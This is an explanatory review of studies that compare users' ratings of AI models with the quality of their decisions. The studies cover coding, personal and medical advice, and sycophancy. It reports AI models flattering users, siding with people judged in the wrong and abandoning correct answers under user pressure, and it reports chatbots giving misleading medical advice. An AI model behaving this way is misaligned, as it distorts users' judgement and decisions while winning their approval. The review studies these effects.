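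People without AI took about 400 seconds per task. The table gives results for the three models that the researchers tested in both forms.

| Model | Change in time per task | Code completions accepted | Chat replies copied | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.19 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.09 |

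Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. Their main evidence is CodeLlama-34b, which programmers liked least even though they worked faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. But GPT-3.5 came first on every measure, so a developer choosing among the three models by ratings or by accepted suggestions would still have picked the one that saved the most time. Three models are too few to show how closely preferences and performance are related in general.

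The difference between the two CodeLlama models is also less clear than it looks. In the chat version, people completed tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model (confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but they copied replies from both models about equally often. The gap in accepted completions, 5% against 9%, could be due to chance. People's preferences therefore didn't reflect a real advantage, which is a weaker finding than people preferring assistants that slow them down.

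Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. In 54% of responses, people who used it for code completion complained that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. The chat version took about ten seconds to reply, compared with five for the other two models, and six people mentioned the delay. Participants could easily notice these problems, but someone who never did the tasks without AI could not see that it saved about a minute per task. This fits the idea that people judge benefit by effort and smoothness, but the researchers drew these explanations from comments after seeing the results.

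People also rated chat as significantly more helpful than code completion, even though they performed similarly with both when using the same model. A single rating for a whole session can hide large differences between tasks. AI cut the time by 26.3% for tasks that involved rearranging data, but increased it by 11.4% for algorithmic puzzles.

How often programmers kept the suggestions they accepted matched performance better than how often they accepted them. The researchers checked whether each accepted completion was still in the person's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Completions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b, which saved more time than CodeLlama-7b, also stayed in the code more often. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it, so code that is still there after a minute has at least passed a first check.

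## Personal and health advice: what happened after the conversation

A programmer can often see within minutes whether a chatbot's suggestion works, but someone who asks how to deal with a difficult manager may not know for weeks whether the advice helped. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with people two to three weeks after such a conversation. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

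### A trial of advice on health, careers and relationships

In July 2025, 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. For these conversations the researchers varied the chatbot's instructions in three ways:

- Safety: the instructions asked for safe advice only briefly, or set out good professional practice in detail.
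- Actionability: the chatbot gave general advice, as a good friend might, or specific steps to take.
- Personalisation: the chatbot either had or lacked the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of eight combinations of three features, each with two options (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). About half of the advice conversations were therefore personalised, and comparing them with the other half gives the effect of personalisation averaged over the other two features. A separate control group of about 250 people talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Everyone answered questions about their mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up, which about 95% completed.

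At the follow-up, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received its suggestions about hobbies.

People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. Little of the advice was dangerous. A filter replaced potentially harmful messages, which were only 0.09% of what the chatbot wrote, before anyone saw them. But safe advice can still be useless, so the fact that many people followed it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

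### Which ratings predicted what people did

Right after the conversation, people rated how specific, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and whether they intended to follow it. Only the ratings for intention and surprise predicted whether they later said they had followed it. Each extra point for intention roughly doubled the odds, and each extra point for surprise raised them by about 14%.

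People's ratings of the advice's value to them made no detectable difference in an analysis that included all six ratings together. Someone who finds advice valuable will usually intend to follow it, and in such an analysis the effect would be attributed to intention. The result therefore shows that the value rating added little to what intention already predicted, though the two might still be correlated.

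In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice if the chatbot had flattered them more, although its overall level of sycophancy made no detectable difference.

These results concern reliance, and Luettgau and colleagues don't report whether any of the immediate ratings predicted later well-being. Their closest question to an ordinary satisfaction rating asked how likely people were to recommend the chatbot, but they left the answers out of their analysis of who followed the advice.

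At the follow-up, participants gave a hindsight rating by answering the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who had followed the advice answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. Part of that gap comes from the question itself, since someone who ignored the advice has little reason to say that it helped. More informatively, neither these answers nor the well-being questionnaire results differed detectably between people who had discussed a problem and people who had discussed a hobby.

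### No lasting advantage over talking about hobbies

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the change in well-being was 0.09 points worse among people who had discussed a problem than in the control group. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points (95% interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better). Such scores usually have a standard deviation close to 1, so a lasting difference of even a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely. Averages could hide harm to a few people, but the share whose answers moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety was also similar in every group, at roughly 6–8%.

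This is weaker evidence against the advice than it looks, because the control group also received advice and mostly followed it. Among people who discussed a problem, the well-being of those who followed the advice had improved by about 0.11 more at the follow-up than that of those who didn't. Even if following the advice caused all of that extra improvement, average well-being would be only about 0.02 higher in the problem groups than in the control group (0.16 × 0.11), because only 16 percentage points more people followed advice in the problem groups. The trial could not have detected a difference that small. We also don't know whether following the advice caused any of the extra improvement, since people who are ready to change their lives may both take advice and feel better.

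The trial also had no group that went without a conversation. Talking about a hobby with a friendly chatbot might do some good, so we can't tell whether neither conversation helped or both helped equally. Well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that any benefit was small, but we don't know how people would have felt without a chatbot.

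The trial doesn't measure decision gain. It relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and some may have counted things they would have done anyway. Well-being is also an indirect measure of a good decision. Someone who takes advice to leave a bad job may have decided well and still feel worse three weeks later, while looking for another. And one 20-minute conversation about one problem can have only a limited effect on a score that covers most of a person's life.

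### Personalised advice

Of the three features, only personalisation changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with non-personalised advice, and people who followed personalised advice rated it slightly better in hindsight. A developer choosing between the two versions by those ratings would have picked the one that left people feeling better. But the benefit was small, and people with the personalised chatbot ended up no better off than those who had talked about hobbies.

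Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people followed personalised advice more because it suited their situation better, but it could also simply have been more persuasive. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested persuasion separately by keeping the recommendation and the evidence the same. The researchers asked 240 American investors to rank the shares of three drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. They chose companies that investors could reasonably rank in any order. They assigned the AI each of the six possible rankings in rotation and told it to argue for that ranking as its own opinion.

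For half of the participants, the AI linked its arguments to personal details such as their job, income and values.

| | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Quality of the AI's responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| AI's ranking judged right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |

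The personal details made people much more likely to change their minds, and their new rankings were closer to the AI's. People noticed that the AI had influenced them more, but their ratings of its quality, correctness and trustworthiness did not differ significantly. A developer relying on those ratings alone would have missed a large effect on what people decided.

The AI's ranking depended on a rota, so there is no reason to think that moving towards it improved anyone's decision. Moving towards it didn't clearly make decisions worse either, because every ranking was defensible. People's confidence in their rankings nevertheless rose after the conversation, by an average of about 7 points out of 100. Some of that increase could have come from spending longer with the information.

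The researchers separately tested matching the AI's writing style to each person's personality, and found no significant effect on decisions or ratings after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Ratings can also depend on how long people have used an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model once a day for five days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of the person's answers to a questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. People's ratings of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without the third group, a developer who added a memory feature and saw ratings change over the five days could have mistaken an effect of familiarity for an effect of the feature.

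### Medical scenarios

Medical questions are a better test of whether AI improves decisions, because doctors can specify the right answers in advance. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford in which 1,298 people in the UK read scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some used one of three language models. The control group used whatever else they liked, and most used a search engine.

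*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper on testing such systems, reports that the models identified the correct condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people with a chatbot chose the right action when deciding where to go for help in less than 44% of cases, no better than the control group. They were worse at identifying the condition, averaging 35% compared with over 40% for people who used search tools, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The control group could search the web, which makes the comparison demanding but also realistic for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot.

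Bean and colleagues found three problems in the conversations. Users often didn't know what information the model needed, the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions, and their replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. In 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information (Nature Asia, 2026).

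The first problem helps explain why the models did so much better alone. A scenario written by a doctor already contains the relevant facts, whereas a worried person might mention a headache but not how suddenly it began. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness. People with real symptoms could answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, though they might also be more frightened.

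The third problem could also make satisfaction ratings unreliable, as with the written explanations of machine translations. But the university's account of the trial includes no ratings of satisfaction or trust, only the accuracy of people's decisions, so it can't show whether people who reached the wrong conclusion were pleased with the help.

The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. More medical knowledge alone might not help much, since these models already identified nearly all the conditions when given the full description. A newer model could still do better by asking users the right questions.

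*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of a newer system, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily urgent care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases and had no users, so it measured the assistant's advice and can't show whether people made better decisions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the set-up of such tests may also account for some of the errors.

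### Chatbots for breakups and exercise

A newer trial, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), found that one conversation could help people with a specific problem. The researchers randomly assigned 254 adults to either a single session with a chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a survey alone. The chatbot asked about the breakup, picked out a belief such as "I'll never find love again" and helped the person question it. The researchers designed it to challenge people because they expected an ordinary chatbot to agree with users too readily.

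Among people who completed the follow-up a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the survey group, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. After about a month, the reductions were 9.8 and 7.3 points. The difference between the groups had shrunk, so the chatbot may mainly have helped people recover sooner.

The results could differ from those of the AI Security Institute's trial because this chatbot followed a structured method for one kind of distress. The outcome was also much more closely related to the conversation than general well-being is. But a benefit was easier to show here because the survey group talked to nobody, and a chat about hobbies might have reduced distress too. About a third of participants didn't complete the one-week follow-up, with similar losses in both groups.

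Right after the session, Menzel and colleagues asked people how supportive and trustworthy the chatbot was and whether they would recommend it. They planned to compare these ratings between the two groups, but not to test whether the people who gave the highest ratings recovered most. The trial is therefore evidence that a chatbot can help, but it doesn't show whether the people it helped gave it higher ratings.

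*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a 2026 paper on exercise coaching, compared ratings with behaviour more directly by testing a standard chatbot against versions with more and less empathy. On average, people rated the less empathetic version as more useful and were more inclined to follow its suggestions, but they walked more steps with the standard one. The difference in steps may mean little, because people kept exercising whichever version they used, and their experience with one version could have affected how they responded to the next. The ratings also depended on when people gave them, since the intention to follow suggestions improved more over time with the more empathetic version.

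## Agreeable assistants: experiments on ratings and judgement that disagree

The breakup chatbot challenged its users, but people may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. If agreement also distorts their judgement, the assistant could earn higher satisfaction ratings while making their decisions worse. Three teams tested this in 2025 and 2026 by giving people more and less sycophantic versions of the same language model, and reached different conclusions.

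### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often assistants side with their users. They took 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven language models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

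They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either cleared them of blame or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. Half talked to a version told to treat their behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and half to a version told to treat it as the opposite. The researchers checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

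Afterwards, people rated the assistant and said how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower their answers were with sycophantic replies than with critical ones. It covers the two experiments that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already described in a preprint with the same title.

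| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its honesty and goodwill | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People therefore preferred the assistant that left them more sure of themselves and less willing to make amends. The effects on judgement were less than half as large when people discussed one of their own conflicts, but the sycophantic assistant's advantage in ratings did not shrink.

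In the remaining experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. The stated source made no significant difference to the effects on judgement. People also didn't seem to notice the slant, as they called the sycophantic assistant "objective" or "fair" in written comments about as often as the critical one. In an exploratory analysis of the live chats, the sycophantic assistant was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may be one way its advice affected people's judgement.

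The experiments show more clearly whether people's judgement got worse in the imagined conflicts than in the real ones. The forum's verdict is a rough standard for the imagined conflicts, and sycophantic replies moved people away from it. Nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts, which the researchers chose to be ambiguous. The critical assistant condemned everyone's behaviour, including that of people who had done nothing wrong, so some of its low ratings may have been justified. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

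Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a validating, challenging or ordinary chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more than the challenging one and were more eager to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they asked users what they enjoyed or what they learned, much as trainees' affective and utility reactions can differ. Neither answer shows whether people handled the relationship better afterwards.

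### An assistant told to put accuracy first

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions. An "objective" version had instructions to value accuracy over agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly.

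| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with objective version (5-point scale) | Feeling respected, compared with objective version (5-point scale) | Improvement in users' emails (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 | +0.78 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | +0.71 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | +0.81 | 0.24 |

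The objective version kept to correct answers far more often than the others, but people were less satisfied with it and felt it respected their views less. They also trusted it less than the default version (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5).

However, these figures come from three separate tests. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark in which a simulated user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. On ordinary exam questions without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions changed how firmly the model held its position, not its knowledge. The ratings come from 200 people who discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In the third test, another 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from the assistant, and a language model graded both drafts.

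So nobody who rated the assistant was relying on it for an answer that could be wrong. Naveed and Fain found a gap between approval in one setting and accuracy in another. They accept that they can't tell from their results whether people would prefer a less accurate assistant if they experienced both its accuracy and its manner in the same task.

The email task comes closest in the study to measuring decision gain. People improved their emails with every version, and the final scores did not differ significantly. But the average improvement was only 0.30 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the objective and default versions ran from −0.13 to +0.18. The study could therefore have missed a difference, in either direction, of about half the average improvement.

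People changed their opinion in roughly 37% of the policy discussions, whichever version they talked to. They lost confidence in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the default. It is hard to say whether losing confidence on a question such as the four-day week was a gain or a loss.

The objective version also differed in manner, because it was instructed to skip "unnecessary praise and filler" and to point out flaws without being asked. Naveed and Fain did not vary manner and disagreement separately, so people may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement.

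In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts, half of the replies were neutral and machine-like and half had the tone of a close friend. The preprint's regression estimates imply that sycophantic replies raised the likelihood of using the assistant again by 0.83 points out of 7, compared with non-sycophantic ones, when the tone was neutral, but by only about 0.26 points when it was friendly. The effect on trust in the assistant's honesty and goodwill fell from 0.61 points to about zero. But tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or would try to repair the relationship.

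Tone therefore seems to have affected ratings, while the verdict affected judgement. If this holds more widely, an assistant that disagrees kindly might lose little approval. The evidence is thin, since the effect of tone on people's intention to return was only just significant and the conflicts were imaginary.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested a much wider range of decisions and included a comparison with people deciding unaided. In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each completed ten of thirty tasks taken from earlier research. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger.

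For each task, people first said which way they were leaning, for example towards keeping more in savings. They were then randomly assigned to no chat, a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with a more sycophantic version. The ordinary assistant ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions meant to imitate products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

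Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

If such advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour, people with opposite leanings should end up further apart. Without a chat, the gap between their average choices was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary assistant narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change.

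Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked how an ordinary assistant would affect the gap if it turned out to be sycophantic. 82.3% predicted that it would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy just before they made their forecasts, which may have made them more pessimistic.

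The size of the narrowing depends partly on three tasks with only two options. When nearly everyone who leans towards an option chooses it, almost any disturbance brings the two groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's stated certainty in those tasks instead of their choices, the gap narrowed by 0.13 standard deviations.

There is no correct amount to give to a stranger, so a narrower gap does not by itself show better decisions. Seven of the thirty tasks did have a right answer, and on these the ordinary assistant improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 55% of it. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it came from an assistant that mostly told people what they were inclined to think. People also became more confident, whether or not the task had a right answer.

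After each chat, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one in a later task, knowing that their choice might count.

| | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic version, compared with ordinary | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2, compared with GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.6 percentage points |

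The extra sycophancy made people like the assistant very slightly less, though the difference in the last column could be due to chance. The more sycophantic version also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so people did give higher ratings to the more informative assistant. Their preference for the newer model was several times larger than their preference for less sycophancy.

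People also tended to want help where it was more likely to be useful. Before each decision, they could say whether they would rather chat about the current task or a later one. They asked for help more often with complex tasks and with tasks that had a right answer, and they later rated chats higher when they had asked for help with the task.

### Compared with another assistant or with none

Cheng and colleagues compared two assistants, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann also observed people deciding alone. This difference explains much of the disagreement about judgement.

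Conlon and Schwardmann found that the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic version of the assistant than with the ordinary one. This supports the conclusion, in agreement with Cheng and colleagues, that sycophancy makes people cling to their first opinion. But comparing the two versions cannot show whether using an assistant is worse than using none. Conlon and Schwardmann also included tasks without a chat, which showed that even the more sycophantic version left people no further apart than they would have been on their own.

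We can't make the same check for the quarrels, because we don't know how strongly people who talked to nobody would have believed they were in the right. The published figures imply that this belief averaged about 4.1 out of 7 after people talked to the critical assistant and 5.2 after they talked to the sycophantic one. If the average without an assistant would have been 5.2, the sycophantic assistant didn't change it and the critical one made people less sure they were right. If it would have been 4.1, the sycophantic assistant caused the whole difference. It could also lie between those figures or outside that range.

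Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide the comparison a developer needs when choosing between two assistants. On the imagined conflicts, where there was a standard to judge by, the higher-rated assistant gave the worse advice. But the experiments don't show that people are worse off asking an ordinary chatbot about a quarrel than thinking it over alone.

### What the assistant can add

The experiments also covered very different decisions. People might be most open to flattery when their moral self-image is at stake, and least open to it when a question has a right answer.

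Conlon and Schwardmann's results offer little support for this. The ordinary assistant brought people's views closer together about as much in moral tasks as in others, and about as much in tasks without a right answer as in tasks with one. However, deciding how to share $3 with a stranger poses little threat to people's self-image, unlike admitting that they treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may do more harm in matters closer to people's identity.

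A right answer doesn't protect people either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. They proposed a rule, said how likely it was to be correct, received another example from a chatbot and tried again, for three rounds in all. The actual rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

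| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's proposed rule | 14.1% |
| No instructions, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's proposed rule | 8.4% |
| No special instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

People with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as people whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Someone who guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel encouraged. But if the chatbot picked that example because it fitted the guess, it is not evidence for the guess, as it would be if the chatbot had picked it at random from all sets of even numbers, where a match by chance is very unlikely.

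Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly logical person who wrongly assumes the examples are random. Let p(h) be the probability people assign to a rule h before seeing anample, and p(h | d) the probability after seeing example d. If each person proposes rule h with probability p(h), and the chatbot draws its example from the proposed rule, then the average of p(h | d) across people equals p(h), so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess, and so becomes surer of it.

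This experiment had no unaided group, and people who saw only 2-4-6 would probably have found the rule even less often. It shows that the ordinary chatbot was a much worse source of examples than chance, but it doesn't show that using the chatbot was worse than having no help.

It may be more useful to ask whether the assistant brings in information the user lacks than whether the question has a right answer. An assistant can explain how tax bands work even while it encourages someone's first guess. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings came closer together in chats where the assistant stated more facts and, in tasks with a right answer, where it mentioned a number close to that answer. In the number game, by contrast, the examples were the only new information, and the chatbot seems to have chosen them to suit the user. When someone asks about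 a quarrel, the assistant has only that person's account of what happened. It can still suggest how the other person may have felt, but the sycophantic version seldom did.

Flattery on its own seems to matter less. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how much people stuck to their leanings, and flattering language was the weakest predictor. In the number game, people whose chatbot was instructed only to praise them found the rule at least as often as those with the ordinary chatbot.

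### What users expect, and whether a warning helps

A biased adviser can still be useful to someone who knows about the bias. If a friend praises everything you cook, "it's fine" probably means something went wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann think many people treat chatbots this way. In their model, users expect some agreement and discount it, so ordinary sycophancy does not distort decisions on average. Users cling to their first opinion only when a chatbot agrees with them more than they are used to.

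This would explain why the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap but the more sycophantic version did not. It also fits the finding that the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, who presumably knew better what to expect. But frequent users may differ from others in many ways, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure what people expected.

The same idea suggests another reading of the quarrel experiments. If people expect a chatbot to take their side, being told they behaved badly should surprise them and carry much more weight than being told they behaved well. Most of the difference between the two groups could then have come from the critical assistant. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, sycophantic replies had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective, which fits this reading. However, many people readily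 called the sycophantic assistant fair, so they didn't seem to suspect any slant, and Batista and Griffiths' account depends on users who don't correct for slant.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether telling people about the slant helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from the earlier experiments. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. Another added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third included this warning and also said that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

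The table gives the effects of the two stronger warnings in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's honesty and goodwill | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
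| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who saw the warnings trusted the chatbot less, but they were not significantly less sure of themselves or more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic assistant without reducing its influence on them.

The figures are less decisive for people's belief that they were in the right. An effect of −0.09 that misses significance is hardly different from one of −0.11 that reaches it. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and the confidence intervals for this belief extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The warning about harm could have raised willingness to repair by at most about 0.09.

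A rough comparison with the earlier live chats further supports their conclusion. Judging from the published confidence intervals, talking to the sycophantic assistant instead of the critical one made people about 0.6 standard deviations more certain that they were in the right, and raised each kind of trust by about 0.3 standard deviations. The warnings therefore removed between a third and two thirds of the extra trust, but only about an eighth of the extra certainty.

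These results also count somewhat against the idea that people already correct for sycophancy, at least in personal conflicts. The warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, which should not have happened if everyone had already expected it to agree with them. Yet their judgement barely changed. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that a chatbot flatters others without thinking it is flattering them, or that it may influence them by making them feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not reduce. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

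This kind of warning would look like a change for the worse to a developer who tracks ratings, since people would be less likely to return. A regulator who tracked trust might think that users had learned to be careful. Both would miss that people's decisions had hardly changed.

### Do users reward sycophancy?

Cheng and colleagues argue that users' preferences create "perverse incentives". People return to assistants that take their side, so companies have little reason to make assistants more critical. If companies also train models on users' ratings, the training will favour agreement directly.

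Conlon and Schwardmann disagree that demand is pushing assistants towards ever more sycophancy. They cite the lower ratings for their more sycophantic version and the behaviour of models that companies sell. They sent the opening messages from their thirty tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. But about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024.

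Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, used a stricter test. They asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, kept the choices on which a model gave a consistent answer, and asked again after stating that the user preferred the opposite. Depending on the model, the answer changed in 5% to 56% of cases. Models changed their answers more often on relationships and workplace matters (32%) than on health (13%). Models with higher scores on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, changed their answers less often.

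We would expect the reverse if users mainly rewarded sycophancy. But Jiang and colleagues use those scores as a measure of general ability, and only 12 of the models had one. Users may have voted for the better models because they wrote better answers, and might have liked them even more if they had been more agreeable.

The experiments on users conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different changes in the assistant.

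| | More critical assistant or ordinary agreement? | Ordinary agreement or more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | People preferred ordinary agreement | Not tested |
| Hall and Hart | People preferred ordinary agreement | Little difference |
| Naveed and Fain | People preferred ordinary agreement | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | People slightly preferred ordinary agreement |

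Together, these experiments suggest that approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's assistants and then levels off or falls slightly. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the level of agreement users like best. A company can also exceed that level, as OpenAI did in 2025 with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew after complaints about flattery.

Both sides of the argument can therefore be partly right. A company has little to gain in ratings from making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic, but its ratings fall if it makes the assistant more critical. Whether that penalty harms users depends on what they use the assistant for. An ordinary assistant helping with a tax calculation can be sycophantic and still leave people better informed. People asking about a quarrel may need a more critical assistant, but they are likely to give it a lower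 rating.

All of these ratings also come from short sessions, and people's preferences may change with longer use. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with sycophantic AI made people less satisfied with their real-life social interactions. Such people might use the assistant more, and its developer could easily mistake the extra use for a sign of good advice.

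## Thumbs-up ratings from people using deployed assistants

The experiments on sycophancy used recruited participants, but companies also collect ratings from people who come to a chatbot with their own questions, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic has compared these ratings with signs that a conversation might mislead the user. OpenAI used such ratings to train a version of GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. Neither company measured decision gain, because nobody knows what these users would have decided without the assistant.

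### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for what they call disempowerment, which can take three forms:

- Reality distortion: the user ends up with false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms that a neighbour is spying on them.
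- Value judgement distortion: the user adopts the assistant's moral judgements in place of their own, for example about whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user does something that doesn't fit their own values, such as sending a partner a message that the assistant wrote.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning whether the conversation was the kind that could lead to it. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor could therefore do harm, but most patients are right to listen. A conversation with high potential for distortion may likewise contain good advice.

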